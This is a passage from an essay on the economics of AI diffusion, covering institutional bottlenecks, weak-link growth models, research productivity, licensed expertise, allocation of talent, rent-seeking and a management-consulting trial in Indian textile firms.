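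Trust that depends on results is a real reason to work in sequence, because nobody can show the results before doing the work. The survey is weak evidence that such trust loosens controls, though. It measured the opinion of people who had chosen to use the tool, whereas an agency gets its freedom from Congress and its own superiors. Pahlka doesn't describe any agency whose early success led to looser rules.

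### People and organisations change slowly

Even a well-run agency with sensible rules has to learn how to use a new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages:

- **Invention** produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns those methods into products.
- **Adoption** is a person's or firm's decision to use a product.
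- **Diffusion** is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require changes to organisations, norms and laws.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that adoption "happens at human speed". He cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

The stages also feed back into one another. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts this feedback with forecasts in which a laboratory develops superintelligence largely in isolation. Self-driving cars had to drive fairly well before anyone would allow them onto more roads, where they could collect the data they needed to improve. The cycle took more than two decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra lists two delays in such cycles: developers wait for data, and people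 may not want to be guinea pigs.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that more capable AI will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. They observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside limits protect the real bottlenecks. They expect users' habits to change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming an institution usually takes collective action and is much less certain. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. This is a strong argument that change will be slow, but it supports reform in sequence only when combined with the feedback cycle, and they don't claim that institutions must reform in any particular order.

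The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors. Either way, some doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, but checking a treatment plan with a chatbot does not change a hospital's staffing, billing or legal liability.

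AI Futures also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On that view, self-driving took decades because the systems needed so much data, and future systems may need far less. That would shorten the time spent collecting data, but not the time people take to accept being test subjects.

The forecasters also expect that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. They don't explain how, and in Pahlka's FISMA example influencing one official would not be enough, because every signatory has to agree. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat very advanced AI as a universal solvent for "the dross and cruft of human institutions".

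Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, warns that gradual effects at first would not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They added in the newsletter in May 2026 that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. If so, AI could help a hacker immediately, years before the agency under attack can use the same AI.

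### Starting early on later obstacles

A capable agent could foresee obstacles and start work on them right away, before running into them. It could predict that the planning office would be overwhelmed, or that an agency that didn't understand its own systems wouldn't know what to do with AI specialists. This is a serious objection because people who worked in these places could often already see the next obstacle.

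In the city that needs five reforms, such an agent could prepare all five at the start. Preparation would then take only the first six months, and the total would fall from seven and a half years to five and a half. If the agent could prepare everything instantly, the total would fall to five years. People would still need that time to agree to each reform and see whether it works. The agent could cut the total to three years if it discovered that three of the five reforms don't depend on one another and could run side by side.

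Some agreements can also come early. Residents can agree to a water contract that ties higher charges to better service, because they can easily check whether service has improved. It is harder to get agreement from people who can't yet tell how a reform will affect them. An agent could help an agency earn trust sooner by choosing a first project that shows results quickly, but the agency still has to produce those results before anyone gives it more freedom.

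Caleb Watney recommends preparation of this kind for AI policy in his 2026 essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects institutions to work out what to do through repeated correction, without a master plan. But he thinks they may have only a few years for trial and error that would normally take a decade. He suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting each try a different approach. He also suggests building technical bodies outside government and attaching them to it later, so they can show results before they need official authority.

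Watney also notes that policy tends to stand still for long periods and then change all at once. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a national programme for education. Such bursts show that governments can make several large changes together under enough pressure, which counts against a strict sequence. Planners can prepare proposals for the next burst but can't control when it comes.

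Between bursts, even a cheap and well-understood proposal can go unadopted. Watney estimates that it would cost about $84 million a year to equip the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses AI progress, to carry out its part of President Trump's AI plan. He sees essentially no downside to the spending and blames the delay largely on inertia, other priorities and a lack of political interest.

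## How far one abundant input can go when others stay scarce

The federal centre in Watney's example needs very little money compared with what companies spend on AI, but it cannot do its part of the plan without it. Some economists think much of the economy works like this. They accept that AI will become extremely capable and cheap, and ask what else production will need. If intelligence is one input to a drug, a house or a water supply, the amount produced also depends on the other inputs. Cowen expects those inputs to limit production more as intelligence becomes plentiful, and these economists try to estimate how much more.

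A weak link is the scarce or slow part of a process that caps the output of the whole. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had gone brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an essay by Charles Jones of Stanford, recounts that the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's theory of development. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that saw the arrival of electric light, antibiotics and the internet.

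That record may mean that computing added little because other things held it back, or that it added a good deal because growth would have slowed without it. Jones (2026) allows for both in the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and suggests that AI might be the next idea needed to keep growth at 2 per cent.

### A formula with two inputs

Let I stand for intelligence and B for everything else a result requires, and let output be

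Y = 2IB / (I + B).

When intelligence (I) and the scarce input (B) are both 1, output (Y) is 1. If B stays at 1, raising I to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. Output can't exceed 2 however large I gets. But if I is 10, doubling B from 1 to 2 raises output from 1.82 to 3.33. When I is 10 and B is 1, a small increase in B adds a hundred times as much output as the same increase in I.

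B includes most of what Amodei lists as limits on intelligence, from slow experiments to legal requirements. Some of these inputs can be bought, so when a shortage of builders or laboratory space holds up work, the price rises and somebody has a reason to supply more. Jones gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that we should stop training them, but there are more today and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Permission can't be supplied in the same way, because nobody can set up a rival office to issue valid signatures, however valuable they become.

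The same formula applies to steps that people must do in order, with Y as the number of projects a team finishes in a given period. Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking. If thinking took no time, the project would still take six years. Most of that saving comes from the first tenfold speedup, which cuts the project to 6.4 years. If thinking instead took up half of the project's time, eliminating that time would at most double Y.

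Both results fail if intelligence can replace B. If the inputs add, so that Y = (I + B)/2, raising I to 100 gives 50.5 instead of 1.98. Amodei's gene drive is such a substitute, because it uses engineering to do what would otherwise take the cooperation of millions of patients.

The results also fail if intelligence increases B. If B grows with the square root of I, for example, raising I to 100 raises B to 10 and output to about 18. Machines that design cheaper pipe-laying robots would increase B, as would an adviser who persuades the finance minister. Most of the disagreement about weak links is over how often and how soon either will happen.

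### How high the ceiling is

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential, each done by people or by machines. Whether output has a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. Total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks if σ is below 1, but has no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. The formula with I and B has an elasticity of 0.5, so its output has a ceiling.

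Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies this to three cases that Jones and Tonetti discuss.

| Elasticity (σ) | All software, 2% of GDP | Half of all paid labour, a third of GDP | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
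| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | 8,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely good software would make the country less than 1 per cent richer, and infinitely good machines for half of all paid work would make it less than a fifth richer. Either result would surprise most people who work on AI. But the results depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for a world with abundant intelligence. In the last column, the same change makes an economy less than four times richer if σ is 0.3 and 8,000 times richer if it is 0.75.

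Besiroglu expects explosive growth, but one of his estimates is close to what this formula gives. He reckoned that ten times as many digital workers, able to do 75 per cent of tasks, would be equivalent to doubling every human input. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, the formula gives a factor of about 1.8. He differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly over how soon the remaining 25 per cent of tasks will be automated.

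Jones and Tonetti try to answer that from history. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at various dates. Across private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain would not have happened. The gain came from handing tasks to machines, whose productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

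The paper calls the measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future, they add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, and they run the model at two speeds. If automation continues at the pace seen in private business, average income in 2060 will be only 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this faster case becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes anything real.

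These are drafts, and their figures change. Jones's slides from about a month later show growth of 13 per cent in 2040 in the fast case. That case also begins in 2020 with growth of at least 4.2 per cent, well above US growth since then. Any such break would therefore have to come later than the dates given.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how quickly the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. In Jones and Tonetti's rough version of the condition, the threshold is about 1.75 per cent a year. They put the historical rate at 1.7 per cent for private business and 4 per cent for computers. Private business is therefore almost exactly at the threshold, and a small error in ChatGPT's judgements could put it on either side. Just above the threshold, an explosion would still take a very long time to arrive, so their claim about the next few decades is more reliable than anything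 the model implies about the next century.

Critics of the paper mostly accept its argument about weak links but reject the pace it predicts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

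Neither side says much about whether machines would be permitted to take over tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, and no union or regulator can object. Their examples of work that might stay with people for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, are tasks that are hard for machines. But a law that requires a doctor's approval or a minister's signature keeps a task with people however well a machine could do it. Such rules would make automation slower than in the model, and if they were permanent, they could create the case in which a few per cent of tasks are never automated.

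In the slower simulation, growth in that case follows the same path as under full automation for the next 75 years. It then falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a per cent a year. During those 75 years, a government could not tell from growth figures alone that a permanent limit lay ahead.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. A drug has to pass every stage of testing to help anyone, but an attacker can stop a hospital or a bank by breaking only one part of it. Jones therefore expects the dangers of very capable AI to arrive sooner than the large gains.

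### Intelligence and physical work

Konrad Kording, who works on AI, and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy differently in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). Their intelligence sector contains any work that a person could do remotely. Their physical sector contains the rest, including surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but must be done in person. Each sector combines its own kind of capital with labour, and workers can move between them. The two sectors' outputs combine, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, to make everything people consume.

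They argue that physical things act on the world and intelligence makes that action less wasteful. Once a truck takes the best route with a full load, for example, a cleverer dispatcher adds nothing. They call this limit intelligence saturation. It arises whenever the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs is below 1 and the physical inputs stay fixed.

They treat the physical side as nearly fixed because it improves so much more slowly than AI. The price of getting AI to do a given task has recently halved about every six months. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later, after adjusting for inflation, and the decline is slowing. Their assumption fits the past well, but people designed those robots. If abundant intelligence can design much cheaper ones, it will enlarge B, and the old price trend will be a poor guide.

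Kording and Marinescu first hold the amount of AI and physical capital constant and let machines take over a growing share of the intelligence tasks. Output rises throughout. Wages rise at first, because each worker in the physical sector has more intelligence to work with, and later fall, because so many people have moved into that sector. This rise and fall depends on the model's weights, two of which they chose to illustrate it. With a larger weight on the physical sector, wages rise throughout.

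In the next scenario, AI itself multiplies while machines take over all intelligence tasks within five years. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and level off. If it doubles only every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete, then recover. They then grow without limit because people can replace physical things with virtual ones.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the gains from AI saturate at a very high level, with unlimited AI raising output to about eighteen times its level before any automation, even without new physical capital. Intelligence initially accounts for about three quarters of income in their model, against a third in Jones and Tonetti's example, and workers replaced by machines move on to expand physical production. The weights are illustrative, so the eighteenfold figure is not a forecast, but it shows that someone can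 accept the theory of weak links and still expect a transformed economy.

Their evidence that extra intelligence eventually stops helping is mixed. Earnings stop rising with cognitive ability among the best-paid few per cent, and two future Nobel prizewinners failed to qualify for a famous American study of gifted children because their IQs were too low. But differences between clever people are weak evidence of what happens when a hospital can consult a thousand experts at once. Computers and communications, a closer comparison, added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while computing power grew far faster.

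In Kording and Marinescu's model, making virtual services better substitutes for physical ones raises output but lowers wages while automation is under way, a conflict the growth forecasts don't show. They mention a tax on virtual substitutes for in-person services as one way to protect workers. Such a tax would deliberately keep the limit on output low, and teachers, carers and shop staff would have good reason to support it. Substituting intelligence for scarce physical work is therefore likely to meet opposition from the people who do that work.

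### Adding millions of researchers

The most promising way to raise the limit set by scarce inputs is to discover things that make those inputs less scarce. AI could supply millions of researchers to do this. Whether they would raise growth depends partly on why the extra human researchers of recent decades have not raised it.

The share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank EIG. The usual explanation, from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), is that each researcher achieves less than before. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. They estimate the number of researchers in each industry by dividing research spending, including spending on equipment,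 by the average wage of a skilled worker, then compare that number with the industry's results. By this measure, keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes a finding that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

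That is a fairly good argument for machine researchers, even though it sounds discouraging. Suppose each 13 years' worth of progress makes the next discovery twice as hard, and research effort jumps tenfold and then stays there. The economy would get about 43 years' worth of progress in 17 years before returning to its old pace. Making a century's worth of progress in a decade, the upper end of what Amodei expects in biology, would take nearly 400 times the present effort. Copies of a program might provide that many minds, but the calculation assumes that research needs nothing else, and the copies would not provide 400 times the laboratories.

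Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They used 45 years of records on the patents of all American firms to study two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. In the first step, patents per unit of research had risen on average. In the second, firms whose patenting grew faster also became more productive, and that link had stayed fairly steady. But even after accounting for patents, average firm growth had declined, so something unrelated to any one firm's inventions was slowing firms down across the board.

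The two studies measure ideas differently, which explains some of the conflict. The 13-year figure measures ideas by the growth that follows them, so anything that slows growth makes researchers look less productive, even if they are inventing as much as ever. The result for chips does not have this weakness, because transistors can be counted whatever happens to the wider economy. Patent counts can overstate invention, since a firm can divide one advance into several patents or patent smaller advances, so a rising count does not prove that ideas have become easier to find.

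If Bloom and colleagues are right, the number of researchers is a constraint and millions more would help, although each would achieve less than the last. If Fort and colleagues are right, more research would still help the firms that did it, because the link between patents and productivity has held, but it would not remove whatever is slowing all the other firms.

EIG suggests three possible causes of that drag. Ideas may spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce may produce fewer new companies, and large firms may use political connections to keep competitors out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have become harder to sell. A commenter on EIG's essay objected that AI systems can pass on everything they have learned within seconds, which would transform the spread of knowledge. That is true of copies with the same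 owner, but a leading firm has good reason not to let its competitors' systems learn from its own. The extra researchers also wouldn't remove any political connections that protect it.

### What the early measurements can tell

If weak links matter, AI should save a lot of time on single tasks but much less across whole jobs, firms and countries. Early studies show this pattern. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, describes a study in which AI made management consultants 12 to 25 per cent more productive on realistic tasks. A review of many such studies found average gains of 15 to 30 per cent.

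Gains were much smaller when researchers looked beyond selected tasks. Kording and Marinescu cite Danish records in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 in which users reported saving 5.4 per cent. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the American figure was 1.4 per cent. The Economist roughly estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth across the whole economy over a year, but considers this estimate almost certainly too generous.

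The small totals are consistent with saturation, as Kording and Marinescu read them, but equally consistent with an early stage of adoption. The fall from 5.4 to 1.4 per cent arose because about three quarters of workers were not yet using AI, and that part of the gap should close as use spreads. The fall from 15 or 30 per cent on a task to 3 or 5 per cent of a working week is closer to what weak links would produce, since most jobs include a lot of work that a chatbot cannot do. But people were also still learning which tasks to give it. The Danish and American figures come from the use of systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Workplaces may also need time to adapt, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

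A study that followed the same firms as their AI improved would provide better evidence. If weak links are the cause, AI will produce more and more drafts, designs or code while finished products increase much less, and delays will build up at particular stages such as review, testing or approval. If the firms are only at an early stage, the output of finished products should start to catch up once they have changed how they work. The two explanations can look alike for years, because firms often reorganise to remove a weak link. A firm can hire more reviewers or automate testing on its own, but it needs a regulator's agreement to shorten an approval.

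## Whether expertise is missing or the incentive to use it

Regulators also decide who may do expert work. In medicine and law, many decisions are reserved for people with long training and a licence, so their time is scarce and expensive. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that AI could let far more people make such decisions well. If so, hospitals and courts already have some of the expertise they seem to lack, in staff whose skills they don't fully use.

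In Autor's account, expertise raises pay when a task requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but controllers train for years, and in 2022 their median pay was $132,250, nearly four times that of crossing guards. Information helps only people who can decide what to do with it, so when computers made it widely available, the people who made the decisions became more valuable. Many had instead expected computers to reduce such pay gaps by giving everyone information. Doctors and lawyers spent less time looking things up, while software replaced many of the clerks and assistants they had relied on.

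Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it can support the decision itself. A worker with good basic training could follow its guidance and take on cases that now go to a doctor or a lawyer. He does not extend this to people with no training. An amateur might insert a catheter by following a video, but would be in trouble if something happened that the video didn't cover. He calls his thesis "not a forecast" but a claim about what is attainable.

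Autor's main example, nurse practitioners, doesn't involve AI. They are American nurses with an extra master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. In the early 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors saw that the country was running short of primary care doctors and that registered nurses could do more than their jobs allowed. They had to set up training programmes, create a certificate and get the rules on medical practice changed, while the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby, opposed them. Between 2011 and 2022 the number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, but Autor calls the main explanation institutional.

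The case shows that nurses can have underused skill and that a master's degree can be enough to bring it out. AI might shorten that training, which would bring the next group of nurses sooner to the point where the founders faced the medical lobby. Autor's reasoning about computers applies here. If AI makes good judgement abundant, whatever else is needed to use that judgement becomes more valuable, and in licensed work that includes the right to act on it.

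Autor cites three studies of early AI tools as evidence that such help works. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56 per cent faster. Professionals who wrote with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and the weakest of them did about as well as the median writer without it. Customer service agents who received suggested replies became about 14 per cent more productive, and new agents took three months to reach a standard that usually took ten. All these people could use the help on their own tasks without anyone else's agreement and had little reason not to.

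In an experiment with radiologists, an AI system's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two thirds of the doctors, but having them did not improve the doctors' diagnoses. The doctors often overrode the system when its predictions were confident, and deferred to it over their own better judgements when its predictions were uncertain. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use such tools. A hospital could instead let the system read some scans alone, but the hospital would then need permission to issue diagnoses that no doctor had made.

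### The cost of keeping people out

It is hard to measure what an economy loses when talented people can't use their talent, because nobody can observe the careers they didn't have. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates the loss using data on the jobs that American women and black men moved into over fifty years. White men made up 94 per cent of doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary.

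In their model, each person has a different talent for each occupation and chooses the one with the highest reward. Two barriers can distort the choice. Discrimination by employers works like a tax, τw, on what a group earns in an occupation. Barriers to education raise the cost of acquiring the skill by a proportion τh. They cover bad schools, colleges that exclude women, and parents who can't pay. The two combine into a single barrier,

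τ = (1 + τh)^η / (1 − τw),

where η, about 0.1, measures how strongly spending on education raises skill. The share of a group that enters an occupation falls with τ raised to a power that depends on how much people's talents differ between occupations. Hsieh and colleagues set that power at 2. If the barrier to law doubles for women, the number of women who become lawyers, relative to the number in any other occupation, falls to a quarter.

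To infer barriers from the jobs people held, they assume that women's and black men's inborn talent, relative to white men's, did not change between 1960 and 2010. They then use pay to distinguish barriers from preferences. If women had simply disliked being lawyers, law firms would have had to pay them extra, but the data show no such pattern. Pay over a working life also helps to separate poor education from discrimination, because poor education affects one generation for life while discrimination affects workers of all ages at once.

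They find that falling barriers explain about 41 per cent of the growth in market output per person over the period. Lower barriers to education alone would have produced 36 per cent of the growth, and less discrimination alone would have produced 8 per cent. Part of the gain came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, and the share explained falls to about a third when the measure includes the value of work at home. It falls to about a fifth under the assumption that people choose occupations only by taste and have the same ability in all of them. Even a fifth is a large effect, but every estimate depends on the assumption about talent.

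Education mattered more than discrimination in these results, and abundant intelligence could help with part of that. A patient, expert tutor that costs almost nothing would make it cheaper for anyone with a phone to learn law or medicine. It would do less about a college that refused to admit women, which the education measure also includes. O'Connor already had the knowledge but needed an employer who would let her use it.

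As women and black men entered skilled occupations, white men's wages ended up about 11 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. White men also held most of the posts with the power to open those occupations sooner. Hsieh and colleagues measure how far the barriers fell but do not try to explain who removed them.

Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing every occupational barrier that remained in 2010 would raise American output by 9.9 per cent, about five years' growth at the average rate of the previous half-century. Abundant intelligence might reduce that gain without removing any barriers. If machines can do most of a lawyer's work, the economy loses less when a woman who would have been a gifted lawyer works as a secretary, but she still loses as much as before.

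### Why talent goes to unproductive work

Removing barriers lets people go where the rewards are highest, which helps everyone else only if the best-rewarded work is useful. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue in *The Allocation of Talent* that in most countries and periods the best-rewarded work has not been useful. The ablest people have often gone into rent-seeking, capturing income that others have produced. The chemist Lavoisier's main occupation was collecting taxes. In India, people have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for official posts that control irrigation water, because the holder can charge farmers for water that is supposed to be free.

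Murphy and colleagues explain such choices by the size of the reward, how widely people can apply their ability, and how much of the result they can keep. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day. An official with broad powers can take a cut of every shipment that enters a port and keep most of that money. An inventor in a large company may see others take the credit.

In their model, the best entrepreneur of each generation improves technology and everyone else then copies the improvement, so that one person's ability sets the economy's growth rate. Suppose the ablest person would improve technology by 3 per cent and the next ablest by 2 per cent. If the ablest takes up rent-seeking instead, growth falls from 3 to 2 per cent for as long as rent-seeking pays better. Rent-seekers also employ people who could have produced something, and they discourage others from starting firms by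 taking a share of profits.

Murphy and colleagues looked for this effect in 91 countries. They roughly measured talent in productive work by the share of college students in engineering, and talent in rent-seeking by the share in law. The table gives the change in annual growth between 1970 and 1985, in percentage points, associated with an extra 10 per cent of students in each subject. The fuller comparison also controls for investment, primary schooling, government spending and political upheaval.

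| Subject and comparison | All 91 countries | 55 countries with at least 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, allowing only for income in 1960 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Engineering, fuller comparison | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Law, allowing only for income in 1960 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Law, fuller comparison | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The regressions are weak evidence, and the historical examples support the argument better. In the full sample, the benefit of engineers disappears after accounting for investment and schooling, which were both higher in countries with many engineering students. The estimates for law are all negative, but only the last is statistically significant. Lawyers also do useful work, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, and what they do varies by country. Slow growth may lead more people to study law, rather than the reverse, since in Murphy and colleagues' theory rent-seeking is more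 attractive in a rich country that grows slowly.

### Cheap expertise for rent-seekers

The argument applies to AI as well as people. Companies will sell AI advice to whoever pays, and a firm that profits from a tariff may pay more for a good lobbying campaign than a town will for a good water plan. The question is whether AI would add more to production or to the fight over what others produce.

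Murphy and colleagues' model gives some reason for hope. In it, rent-seekers take a fixed share of profits and divide it in proportion to their ability. If AI makes all of them ten times as able, they take the same total share and divide it the same way. If AI also makes producers more able, output rises, and everyone else keeps the same proportion of a larger total.

But people also spend money on the fight itself. Suppose two companies want a licence worth V, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of all the legal work that the two of them pay for. If the first company buys x units of work, the second buys y, and each unit costs c, the first expects to gain

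V × x / (x + y) − c × x.

When both companies choose as well as they can, each buys V/(4c) units of legal work and spends V/4. For a licence worth $1 million, that is $250,000 each. If AI makes legal work a hundred times cheaper for both, each company buys a hundred times as much and still spends $250,000. The odds stay even, and half the value of the licence still goes on the dispute. If legal work becomes cheaper for only one company, that company wins about 99 per cent of the time, and both spend much less because the other has almost given up competing.

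This calculation leaves out some limits on real disputes. A judge can read only so many pages, and beyond some point an extra argument no longer improves anyone's chances. The companies would then spend less, but everybody else's cases would be held up waiting for the judge. Cheaper legal work also makes more disputes worth starting. For example, residents who could never afford a planning lawyer could use AI to object to a building project.

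Weak links may make this worse, because rent-seeking could expand faster than production in the early years of abundant intelligence. A new drug or a housing estate needs laboratories, land and builders, so more intelligence alone can't produce much more of either, whereas a lobbying campaign or a lawsuit consists largely of research and argument, which AI can supply directly.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Much rent-seeking depends on holding a particular post, such as being the official in charge of a canal, and AI can't create more of those posts. Tax inspectors and auditors could use AI too, and in Phnom Penh a computerised customer database helped end corruption. If AI speeds up growth, starting a company becomes more rewarding compared with fighting over existing wealth. And if machines draft contracts cheaply, fewer gifted students may choose law.

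The direction still depends on the rewards in each country, which matter more now because they influence what machines do as well as what people do. Murphy and colleagues find that when rent-seekers can take a smaller share of profits, income rises at once, and where the ablest people had been rent-seekers, growth also rises permanently. A country that made that reform before intelligence became abundant would get more from it than one that waited.

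### Free advice for Indian textile mills

An experiment that gives people knowledge for free can show how often they fail to do something simply because they don't know it would benefit them, which we can't learn from arguments about rewards. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that offered free management consulting to large textile firms in India and compared their results with those of similar firms.

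J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the trial in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. The trial covered 17 firms around Mumbai, which had 28 plants between them and an average of about 270 employees each. Their factory floors were often dirty, and many firms had no system for storing yarn and spare parts. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

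In the first month, consultants from an international firm spent about 15 days at every plant. They set up measurements of its output, quality and inventory, and gave it a detailed report with recommendations. They then spent four more months, at about 15 days a month, helping the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms introduce 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included recording every defect by type, studying the records each day, and keeping the floor clear so that materials could move. Afterwards the consultants gave light advice to all the plants in return for data.

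At the plants that received the extra help, quality defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 per cent. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The researchers estimated from these improvements that each plant would make about $325,000 more profit a year. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study covered only 17 firms, but within three years the firms that received the help had opened more new plants than the others, which suggests that the gains were real.

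Bloom and colleagues conclude that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. J-PAL calls the evidence for this speculative and describes two kinds of ignorance. Owners often hadn't heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about widespread ones, such as measuring defects, but apparently didn't believe these would raise profits. An adviser can correct the first kind by telling owners about the practice, but correcting the second may require a demonstration in the owner's own factory.

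The comparison firms had also received a consultant's report on what was wrong and how to fix it. The trial therefore shows that four months of help on the factory floor added a great deal to good written advice. AI could now write a report like that for very little. It could also supply some of the later help, such as analysing each day's defects or answering a foreman who says a new system can't work. But somebody still had to clear the floor, label the yarn and hold the meeting, and it probably helped that a person from outside kept coming back to check.

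The 38 practices included bonuses for workers and managers who performed well, so some of the consultants' advice was about how to change incentives. The owners who received it had the authority to act on it and would keep most of the extra profit. Phnom Penh's water utility had no such owner, so managers who received the same advice there in 1993 would have had much less reason to follow it.

Before the consultants arrived, competition had not forced badly run mills to improve or close. Bloom and colleagues found that a shortage of managers' time seemed to stop firms from expanding at one another's expense.

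Researchers found the same shortage when they returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Managers leaving and directors lacking time were among the most common reasons for dropping practices. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

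AI could help with some of this. An AI adviser that stayed at the plant would keep a record of why the daily meeting began and could explain it to each new manager. It could also advise a nearby competitor, which the firm with the good practices had no reason to do. Spreading basic management knowledge among privately owned factories is therefore one of the more promising uses of abundant intelligence. The directors' lack of time is harder to fix, because even if AI shortens the daily report to three lines, a director still has to read them and make somebody act.

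### A better way to cut footballs

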